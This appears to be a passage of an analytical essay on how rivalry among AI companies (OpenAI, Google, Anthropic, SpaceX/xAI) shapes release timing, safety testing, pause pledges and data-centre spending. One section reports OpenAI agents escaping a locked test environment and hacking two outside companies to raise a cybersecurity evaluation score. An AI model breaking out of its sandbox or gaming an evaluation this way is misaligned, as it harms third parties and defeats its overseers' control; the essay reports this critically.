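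In a December 2018 email, Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. Seven months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, much less than Musk had called for, yet within four years of his email OpenAI had released ChatGPT and put Google on the defensive. Musk had written in 2016 that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. If every company follows that rule, each will act as if its rivals were stronger than they are, and competition may speed up development even when the actual gap is wide.

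Some people at OpenAI objected to racing. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that the organisation was not willing to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Musk left the board the following month. According to testimony by the researcher Josh Achiam, reported by Piedmont Exedra, Musk told staff that he wanted to work independently so that he could move faster against DeepMind. Several safety researchers questioned whether starting a race was wise. Achiam says that Musk called him a jackass for asking, but Musk denied this in court, according to The Verge (2026).

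### Musk's reasons for building xAI

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said that AGI was going to happen and that he could be either a spectator or a participant. As a participant, he could create "a competitive alternative" to Google DeepMind and to OpenAI with Microsoft, according to CMSWire's *Elon Musk launches xAI to solve the universe's biggest mysteries*. He also called xAI "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). He gave almost the same reason for founding OpenAI, testifying at the trial that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google when it had all the money, computers and talent (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*).

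An attempt to counterbalance one leader thus produced a second, and Musk then founded xAI to counterbalance both. If his account is sincere, xAI brought money and engineers into the field because of the competition already there.

By August 2026 Musk's argument had changed. He told staff at Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) relayed the remark from The Information and objected that being first doesn't help if nobody can control the result. The argument would make sense if the first builder could shape an AI's behavior before losing control of it, but nothing in the report suggests that Musk said this.

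### ChatGPT and Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had had similar technology for more than two years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Search Engine Land summarised. Its chatbot model, LaMDA, was available to only a few people. Google's executives worried about accuracy and safety, and about angering publishers whose articles a chatbot would condense without sending them readers. Google also had a $149 billion search business to protect, so the replacement effect gave it another reason to wait.

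Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT, and within three weeks of its launch the company had moved people from research, trust and safety and other departments to work on AI prototypes and products, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned to review its plans. A slide presentation listed more than 20 products for 2023, according to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald reprinted as *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Google gave one team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz.

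Google announced Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, on February 6, 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Bard ran on LaMDA, a model Google already had. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21, which was 111 days after ChatGPT's release. The Information later found that the Bard team had grown to several hundred people and could finish a feature in a week that might once have taken a quarter.

In the first few months, ChatGPT led Google to release an old model sooner and drew researchers into product work. A gain in capability may have followed. In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind, which had been competing for its computing capacity. Sutskever had heard in 2017 that large jobs at Brain used up DeepMind's share. The combined laboratory released its first Gemini models that December, and the largest roughly matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training 16 months earlier. The code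 red probably helped Google catch up, but it had not yet advanced the frontier.

In the same year, Anthropic was a rare example of a company holding back alone. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, as it explained a year later, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before the end of the year, so Anthropic's restraint delayed its own product but delayed public access to this kind of AI only until then.

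### DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering, and R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", and on January 31 OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

OpenAI launched o3-mini 11 days after R1 appeared, but it had shown the model on December 20 and planned to launch it around the end of January. Three days before R1 appeared, Altman said that o3-mini was finished and about two weeks from release. R1 therefore had nothing to do with building o3-mini and can have moved its launch by only a few days. R1 had a clearer effect on access. On January 23 Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would also get o3-mini, and in February OpenAI began showing users more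 of its models' reasoning, as R1 already did.

Alibaba, another Chinese developer, released Qwen2.5-Max on January 29, nine days after R1's release. It was the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of Alibaba's customers were on holiday, which suggests a hurried launch. But no company can train a large model from scratch in nine days, so here too R1 could affect only the release. R1's influence on later models, through the training method DeepSeek published, would have taken longer to appear.

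### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

OpenAI declared its own code red three years after ChatGPT's launch, in a memo Altman sent to staff on December 1, 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 on November 18. Altman paused work on advertising, shopping agents, health tools and an assistant called Pulse so that staff could focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. He also set up a daily call and encouraged temporary transfers between teams, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' As Google Catches Up In AI Race*, which quoted The Verge.

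Fortune (2025) reported that the memo also said a new reasoning model would be released the following week and already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Since the model was already beating Gemini 3 in tests on December 1, it can't have resulted from an order given that day. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months.

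Unlike Google's in 2022, the transfers took people mainly from other products, so there is less reason to think they slowed research. They may even have helped it, if pausing side projects freed some compute. OpenAI also had a financial reason to react. It was counting on raising another $100 billion, according to Fortune, and investors might have hesitated if users were leaving for Google. Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) contrasted the mood with the previous December, when ChatGPT was growing so fast that OpenAI complained that it was struggling to find enough computing power.

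### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In the clearest episode of 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped training its models. On July 21 the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

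In August the blogger thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had judged its new model, Astra, to have reached the "critical" threshold in the company's safety rules. OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions, but Altman still meant to release it soon. By September 9, fifty days after OpenAI disclosed the hacking, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Intelligence Index.

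OpenAI hasn't published the length of the pause, so we can't calculate how much it will delay the company's next models. But the episode shows that a company can stop alone, at least briefly, when a danger is obvious and has already harmed outsiders. OpenAI may have hurried the release because Anthropic and Google were close behind, or its engineers may simply have fixed the fault. That April, Anthropic described a finished model, Claude Mythos, but withheld it for security reasons because it could find and exploit flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. The best existing model was then ahead of the best public one, although competition gave Anthropic a strong reason to sell it.

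### How often companies release models

OpenAI took 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and about 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6. The shorter last interval does not necessarily mean that the pace more than doubled, because OpenAI also released many models in between and chooses which ones get a new whole number. Intervals within a single series are easier to compare.

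| Model | Released | Days since the previous model in the series |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 |

Anthropic's intervals between releases hardly changed over this period, although competition was intense and its models improved a great deal. OpenAI's shortest interval ended with the model it released in response to Gemini 3. Releases also differ greatly in how much they improve on earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on schedule but scored barely higher than its predecessor on Epoch AI's index.

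Extrapolating the intervals between releases can produce absurd results. The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, fitted a straight line to the dates of frontier releases and found that it predicted roughly one new model a day by January 2027. Hammond questioned whether daily releases would make sense and expected companies to keep most models private by then. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's two most recent Astra models still came out about ten weeks apart. Any straight line through shrinking intervals eventually reaches zero, so the forecast depends more on the choice of a straight line than on how fast companies build models.

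### Less time for testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months on further work and testing before releasing it in March 2023. It launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet the launch date. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

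In April 2025 the Financial Times spoke to people who had tested OpenAI's models. One had six months to test GPT-4, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. The people it spoke to blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI attributed the change partly to more efficient, automated tests. That is plausible, but automation doesn't explain why outside testers got so few days.

The trial added evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, when Mira Murati was its chief technology officer. According to Big Technology, Murati testified that Altman had told her the model did not need a review by the company's deployment safety board. Her testimony concerned Altman's honesty and doesn't establish that he wanted to beat a particular rival.

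Google also relaxed its checks after ChatGPT's release. The slide presentation from early 2023 listed accuracy and safety as priorities for the search chatbot, but said that in other products Google would only try to reduce hateful or toxic output, not prevent it altogether. The Information reported that lawyers could review a new Bard feature within a day.

Testing is the best-documented sacrifice companies have made for speed, and the time they can gain by cutting it is roughly limited to the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. If OpenAI cut that delay from seven months to one, people would get each later model six months sooner, but OpenAI would not have built it any faster.

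### What company leaders say about slowing down

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin* as a sign that each company would rather slow down if its rivals did too.

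In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. In July employees of leading AI companies launched a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international framework able to slow AI development. It gathered more than 1,200 signatures from staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Altman, Hassabis and Musk also voiced support after Amodei published an essay on pacing in September.

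Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the petition, said that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than that of 2026. They feared that AI would soon do most AI research by itself, making progress too fast to manage. Hammond said this could mean a jump like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. For people who expect this, rivalry among AI companies will matter most once that acceleration begins.

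Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone slowed down. The leaders' statements fit this description only partly. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company whose rivals had stopped would keep going and take the lead, but Hassabis said he would favour pausing if the others did. That preference would make it a coordination problem, which companies can solve without penalties for cheating if they trust each other to stop. His answer at a conference committed nobody to pausing, so it doesn't establish which of the two problems Google faces.

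Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, rejected the comparison. He argued that AI had become so dangerous that continuing was irrational even for a company acting alone, and that if one company stopped, others could follow more easily. His position resembles the high-risk case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where a leader slows down regardless of what its rival does. Thezvi, who quoted Irving, did not think the danger had reached that point but had become much less sure. OpenAI's pause is some support for Irving's claim that stopping alone is rational. There is little sign that it made stopping easier for others, since the other companies reviewed their own systems after the hacking without announcing a halt.

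### Rivals as an excuse

Blaming competitors is convenient for an executive who wants to build AGI anyway, because it makes continuing look unavoidable and shifts responsibility to people outside the company. The executive also risks little by supporting a common limit on speed when no such limit seems likely. The White House accord doesn't restrict how fast its signatories develop AI.

Even in private emails, these people stood to gain if colleagues shared their fear of Google, though they may have feared it sincerely. When Musk warned in January 2018 that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, he wanted OpenAI to become part of Tesla, which he ran. A few months earlier he had demanded majority ownership and initial control of a new OpenAI company. During those negotiations, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns within two or three years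 drive their decisions. Scott's email to Nadella helped make the case for a large investment, and by January 2023 a Microsoft memo projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion.

Musk's public record is the hardest to reconcile with reluctance. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and according to OpenAI, he started xAI the same month. The judge at the trial said Musk was building a company in "the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

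Several companies have also promised to stop under certain conditions, as Senator Bernie Sanders reminded them in an August 2026 letter reproduced by thezvi. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety procedures could not keep up with its models, and Meta and OpenAI promised in 2025 to stop development at a critical level of risk until they had adequate safeguards. If rivals really left a company no choice, it could not keep such a promise. OpenAI partly recognised this problem in its 2025 rules, which allow it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's unilateral decision in November 2026 to delay a training run also suggests that companies have some room to choose.

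Whether a company sincerely fears its rivals matters for the date of AGI, because a company that does would slow down if they disappeared, while one that is using them as an excuse would continue at the same speed. Google's behavior before and after ChatGPT's release is the closest thing to a test. Google kept LaMDA from the general public for more than two years when it had no popular competitor, then opened a chatbot to everyone less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Competitive pressure clearly affected when Google released its chatbots.

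Google kept building larger models while it waited. In April 2022, months before ChatGPT, it announced PaLM, which had about three times as many parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) as GPT-3. So Google was willing to pay for frontier research before a chatbot threatened its search business. It may have done so partly to stay ahead of OpenAI in research, though, so PaLM doesn't show how fast Google would have moved without any rivals.

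## Spending on data centres and chips

In 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together spent about $60 billion on long-lived assets. For 2026 they plan to spend about $370 billion, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. If rivalry caused much of this increase, spending is probably the main way it has affected the pace of AI development. But customers have also wanted more compute than the companies can supply, and that demand would have led them to build even if they had not feared competitors.

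### Capital expenditure since 2022

These are the totals by calendar year, in billions of dollars, with Amazon and Meta for scale.

| Year | Microsoft | Alphabet | SpaceX | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28 | 31 | – | 64 | 32 |
| 2023 | 41 | 32 | about 4 | 53 | 28 |
| 2024 | 76 | 53 | over 10 | 83 | 39 |
| 2025 | 118 | 91 | 21 | about 130 | 72 |
| 2026 (plan) | about 170 | 195–205 | 28.5 in the first half | about 200 | up to 145 |

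Amazon's figures include warehouses, and SpaceX's include rockets and satellites. Of the $20.7 billion SpaceX spent in 2025, $12.7 billion went to AI. SpaceX was private until June 2026, and its figures for 2023 and 2024 are approximate and come from comparisons with later spending in Phillips (2026), *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next*.

Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion between July and September 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier and equal to 40% of its revenue, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). It would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to carry out its plan for the year. Alphabet has raised that plan twice. In February it announced $175 billion to $185 billion, when analysts expected less than $120 billion,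 according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026). By July the range was $195 billion to $205 billion, and S&P Global (2026) reported that management expected a further increase in 2027.

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the same three months. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it had forecast more than $50 billion. Amy Hood, its finance chief, said the shortfall was due to other companies delivering capacity late. She expected Microsoft to spend more than $50 billion in the final quarter and about $170 billion in the calendar year, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

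SpaceX is smaller but has grown faster. Its capital expenditure reached $18.4 billion between April and June 2026, including $15.8 billion for AI, according to Fortune (2026). The AI spending was six times the AI segment's revenue for the quarter.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

Microsoft spent about $88 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, which ended in June, and about $118 billion in calendar 2025. Comparing Microsoft's fiscal year with Alphabet's calendar year therefore understates Microsoft's 2025 spending by about a quarter.

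Companies also differ in which leases they count as capital expenditure. Microsoft includes finance leases, which are close to buying something on credit, but leaves out operating leases, which are ordinary rent. Between April and June 2026 it reported capital expenditure of $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, and paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. Alphabet counts only cash purchases, so its $44.9 billion for that quarter should be compared with Microsoft's $35.8 billion.

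A company can even lower its reported capital expenditure by changing an accounting assumption. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it would now assume its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building that lasts 15 years, so accountants treat it much like a purchase. The same lease covers only 60% of the life of a building that lasts 25 years, so they treat it as rent. Hood said the change would reduce the year's reported spending to about $175 billion, although Microsoft's investment plans were otherwise the same.

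Purchase commitments are promises to pay later, and they don't count as capital expenditure until the goods arrive. Alphabet listed $1.08 trillion of commitments in its latest quarterly filing, some running beyond 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has mostly rented its compute, so its capital expenditure is a poor measure of its size. It plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). An earlier draft gave a figure of up to $750 billion, including as much as $150 billion still under negotiation, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

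Adding AI developers' rental commitments to cloud companies' spending counts the same machines twice. For example, Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. These payments are rent on machines already included in Microsoft's capital expenditure.

Google's capital expenditure excludes some of the compute it supplies to other companies. Google sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and goods awaiting sale count as inventory. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company hasn't explained the increase, but unsold TPU systems are probably part of it.

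### How much compute the money buys

SpaceX's computing capacity rose from 0.4 gigawatts to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). According to its accounts, SpaceX spent $23.5 billion on AI in the first half of 2026 and $12.7 billion in all of 2025, so the extra gigawatt cost roughly $24 billion to $36 billion. The lower figure assumes that none of the 2025 spending fell in the second half of that year, and the higher figure assumes that all of it did. The estimate may be too high, because part of the money went to Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis that SpaceX was still building, or too low if SpaceX leased some of its chips.

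Microsoft said it was on course to double its capacity in two years and had added a gigawatt between April and June, as much as SpaceX added in a year. But Microsoft's data centres also run ordinary business software, so its advantage in AI is smaller than this comparison implies. Google probably has the most AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that Google held about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, mainly in TPUs.

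Announced capacity can far exceed working capacity. In January 2026 Musk described Colossus 2 as the first gigawatt training cluster in operation. Epoch AI, which tracks large sites through satellite images and permits, estimated from the cooling equipment that Colossus 2 could then run at only about 350 megawatts. A building can hold chips for months before it has enough cooling and power to run them all.

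Higher prices also make spending grow faster than compute. Microsoft's quarterly capital expenditure rose by 30% between the autumn of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, and Hood has said that higher component prices account for some of its spending. As an illustration, if chips and other short-lived equipment made up two thirds of that spending and cost 15% more than a year earlier, with other prices unchanged, average prices would have risen by 10% and Microsoft would have bought only about 18% more.

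Much of this compute isn't used to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on serving customers. Most of the research spending went to experiments and models OpenAI didn't release, and only a small part went to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI has gained hundreds of millions of users since then, so serving customers may now account for a larger share of its compute spending.

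Cloud companies have to divide their computing capacity between customers and their own AI work. Alphabet expected its cloud business to take slightly more than half of its AI compute in 2026, leaving the rest for Search, the Gemini app and all of DeepMind's research. In October 2025, Satya Nadella said Microsoft had turned away some business because it had to fund its own research and models, which he expected to set the company apart in the long run (CRN Asia, *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). When a company turns away paying customers to train its own models, rivalry is a more likely motive than current sales, but Nadella didn't say how much capacity Microsoft held back.

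### Does rivalry cause the spending?

The best-known statement in favour of this explanation came from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who said on an earnings call in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was more explicit in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that reaching superintelligence late was the greater risk.

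Pichai's remark may reflect expected demand rather than competition. He added that Google could find other uses for data centres it did not need. A company that expected strong demand and could reuse any surplus would want to build early even without competitors. Zuckerberg's reasoning is harder to explain without competition, because he accepted a loss to avoid being late.

The companies have repeatedly raised their spending after one another, but this is weaker evidence of a race than it looks, because they report their results within days of one another. On October 29, 2025, Alphabet raised its plan for the year to between $91 billion and $93 billion, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). The same day, Microsoft announced quarterly spending of $34.9 billion, after predicting $30 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft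 (2025). In February 2026, Amazon announced its plan for about $200 billion one day after Alphabet announced its own. No company can draw up a budget of that size in a day. The companies may have learned of one another's intentions earlier, through suppliers and building permits, but they also saw the same rise in orders and the same chip prices, so their plans would have risen together even if they hadn't.

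In October 2025 Hood said, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend." She meant that Microsoft was behind on customers' orders, though the remark could be mistaken for one about catching up with rivals. CIO Dive reported that Microsoft had too little capacity to meet demand and expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026. In October 2026 Hood said that demand still exceeded supply. Customers had by then signed contracts worth $677 billion in future revenue, according to Microsoft's earnings release, *FY27 Q1*.

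This is strong evidence that the cloud companies could sell nearly everything they built. But some of their largest customers are themselves competing to develop frontier AI, and if OpenAI orders compute to stay ahead of Anthropic, Microsoft records the order as customer demand. Nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier AI companies, so its current sales depend little on this competition. Its future sales depend on it much more, since its contracted revenue grew by 84% that year with OpenAI's orders included and by 25% without them.

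Competition is part of the reason cloud companies build quickly, even when they are building to meet ordinary customer demand. A company with no rivals could leave its customers waiting or raise its prices, and might prefer that to building more data centres. If Microsoft did this, it would lose those customers to Amazon or Google.

Meta and SpaceX had no queue of cloud orders to explain their spending, so they are a better test of whether rivalry drove it. Meta built its data centres mainly for its own apps, yet its capital expenditure grew about 2.6 times between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 2.5 to 2.9 times at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI, earned $3.2 billion in 2025 and spent four times as much on long-lived assets. Meta could have expected AI to sell more advertising, and its spending may have paid for itself that way. SpaceX seems to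 be the clearest example of spending driven by rivalry, since Musk founded xAI to compete with Google and OpenAI.

Easy access to money made this spending possible, though it doesn't explain why companies wanted data centres. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion between July and September 2026, but its capital expenditure exceeded the cash from its business by $9.1 billion. It issued $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares and bought back none of its stock. SpaceX borrowed $25 billion in June, shortly after first selling shares to the public. Lenders have since become warier. According to Tunguz, the bonds that mature in 2031 later traded at 98 cents on the dollar and those that mature in 2056 at 91 cents, so a new loan would cost SpaceX more. If financing becomes more expensive, companies could have to stop building data centres even if their rivalry stays as intense.

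Alphabet said its 2026 spending increase would provide computing for DeepMind and meet demand from cloud customers, according to Kaohoon International's *Alphabet Projects 2026 Capex Surge after Strong Quarterly Results*. Demand probably explains most of the cloud companies' increase since 2025, and rivalry explains more of what SpaceX and Meta spent. Nobody outside the companies can calculate what percentage of the spending is due to each.

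Better data could help show whether companies are spending to keep up with rivals or to meet customer demand. The papers that executives give their boards before a large purchase usually forecast sales and the return on the investment. It would be direct evidence of racing if companies approved data centres with forecast returns below their usual standard and gave a competitor's progress as the reason. Monthly records of how each company divides its compute would also help. A company that shifts chips from customers to research just after a rival's release is probably not responding to customer demand.

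Unplanned setbacks at one company could also help show whether its rivals build data centres to meet demand or to stay ahead. If a local authority blocks one company's data centre for reasons unrelated to AI, its customers will turn to other suppliers. Rivals that build to meet demand should then build more, while those that build mainly to stay ahead are under less pressure and could build less. Microsoft's late deliveries in the autumn of 2026 were a setback of this kind, but the test works only if the same shortage didn't delay everyone else.

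According to Hood, Microsoft could also cut its spending if demand fell. When an analyst asked in July what would happen if the industry had built too much, she answered that most of the money goes on chips, which Microsoft can order late, and that the company would buy fewer. If she is right, a fall in customer demand would show within a few quarters how much Microsoft is willing to spend purely to compete with its rivals.

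### What happens when chips, memory and power are scarce

When AI companies bid against each other for compute, suppliers can't produce much more of it quickly. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory used alongside them. New factories take years to build and equip, and a large data centre may wait just as long for a grid connection or for gas turbines to generate its own power.

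One 2026 contract shows how tight the market for chips has become. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. That comes to about $8,400 a month per chip, or $11.50 an hour, while Nvidia's older H100 rented for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. Google may be getting much faster chips, so the two prices aren't strictly comparable, but it was clearly willing to pay a lot to avoid waiting.

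AI companies can also outbid buyers in other industries. Memory makers can use the same factories to supply AI servers or PCs, and Microsoft told investors in July that rising component costs were making PCs more expensive. Its revenue from Windows licences and devices fell by 22% in the following quarter, partly because sales had been unusually strong a year earlier, when support for Windows 10 ended. The fall still suggests that AI companies can get some memory that would otherwise have gone into PCs, before new factories open.

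A simple formula shows how much depends on suppliers' response. Suppose that the supply of compute grows by e% when its price rises by 1%. Spending is price times quantity, so if rivalry multiplies total spending by k, it multiplies the amount of compute by

k^(e/(1 + e)).

Suppose rivalry raises spending by half, so that k is 1.5. In the first year suppliers can't increase output much, and e might be 0.25. The companies then get only 8% more compute and pay 38% more for each unit. If e reaches 3 after several years, once new factories and power plants have opened, the same increase in spending brings 36% more compute at prices 11% higher. A large rise in spending can therefore have a small effect at first, because e is lower then. These values of e are illustrations, not estimates.

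Long contracts make chip makers more willing to expand, because a company that builds a factory risks ruin if orders then stop. Alphabet's commitments beyond 2031 and Anthropic's payments to Microsoft until 2033 make expansion safer. High prices also leave suppliers such as Nvidia with more profit to spend on designing better chips. As a more distant solution to the power shortage, SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that its rockets could put large numbers of AI computing satellites into orbit.

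Rivalry's effect on compute depends on how far away AGI is. If AGI is two years off, chip factories that companies pay for today will open too late to contribute, and bidding mostly determines who gets the existing chips. If it is ten years off, much of the compute that produces it could come from factories and power plants that today's rivalry helped finance.

### SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google

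xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, in 122 days, far faster than is usual, so that it could catch up with older rivals. By the summer of 2026 it was renting the whole site to one of them.

SpaceX wanted to train its most advanced models jointly across Colossus 1 and two newer sites more than ten miles away, but ran into technical problems, according to iFeng's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Ageing network equipment slowed the link between Colossus 1 and the newer sites. Colossus 1 also held several generations of Nvidia chips and some older accelerators, while the newer sites had more uniform equipment. Machines in a joint training run have to stay in step, so the fastest chips wait for the slowest. SpaceX decided it would earn more by renting out Colossus 1 than by fixing these problems. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*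 (2026) also reports this, drawing on Bloomberg.

Anthropic badly needed the machines. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how the company had been limiting subscribers' use of Claude at busy hours. Alderson thought SpaceX had several reasons for the deal, including wanting to show investors some revenue before its shares went on sale. According to Verdict, Anthropic took more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 and soon extended the agreement to Colossus 2. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

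Google signed its own lease with SpaceX in June, running from October 2026 to June 2029. Google called the deal a short-term bridge to meet demand for its business AI service. Either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice from the end of 2026. The two leases would bring SpaceX more than $70 billion if they ran to full term. SpaceX reported only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed that quarter, probably because it could not count on payments that a customer can cancel.

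The New York Times reported on November 23 that SpaceX's rental business had grown much larger. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity Anthropic had ordered, which was due in December, while Google was paying about $800 million a month, according to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). Rent from the two companies made up more than half of SpaceX's revenue. At those rates, they would pay about $47 billion a year, enough to cover three quarters of SpaceX's AI capital expenditure at last spring's pace.

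*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk told staff a chip's earnings mattered more than a model's benchmark scores. He said AI companies that couldn't cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out, and warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting chips. For every chip it uses to train Grok, SpaceX now gives up the rent that Anthropic or Google would have paid.

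The leases undo some of the waste of duplication by concentrating compute in one company, which also speeds up the leaders. In the earlier example, competition drew in enough extra money for three companies to have 60 units of compute each, while a single company without competition would have had 100. If one of the three rented another's whole share, it would have 120 units, more than the single company.

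In practice the gain is smaller. Anthropic can't easily join a site with slow connections and mixed chips to its other data centres for one very large training run, any more than SpaceX could. Such a site is better suited to answering customers' questions, because that work consists of many small, separate jobs. But the lease can still speed up research. If Anthropic moves customers' requests to Colossus 1, it can use better-connected chips elsewhere for research, and it earns more when it no longer has to ration Claude.

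It is less certain whether the rivalry increased the industry's total compute. Without xAI, many of the same chips might have gone to Anthropic's own suppliers. Colossus added more to the total if power and buildings were scarcer than chips, because xAI installed its own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid and built faster than others. The 1.4 gigawatts that SpaceX had by June are therefore an upper limit on what its entry contributed, and the true figure is probably much lower.

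SpaceX is still competing in frontier AI. It was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 when it signed the first lease, and Musk has said he might have to take capacity back if compute became extremely scarce. Until then, Anthropic's rent helps pay for data centres that SpaceX could later use to compete with it. But SpaceX would lose a large part of its revenue by cancelling, so it now has a financial interest in Anthropic's growth, much as Microsoft has in OpenAI's.

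The 90-day clause also makes this lease unusually easy for Anthropic to give up. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of the company's other commitments are fixed, while its own customers can leave at any time. A company in that position saves little money by slowing down. If customers left, Anthropic would still be paying for the machines, and research would be the most obvious use for them.

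## Researchers and ideas moving between companies

A company that can't buy more chips can still hire researchers who know how to get more out of the chips it has. Experienced researchers are also scarce, and training new ones can take longer than building a factory. Researchers who change companies bring what they learned at their last employer, so hiring can spread ideas as well as raise pay.

### Hiring and departures

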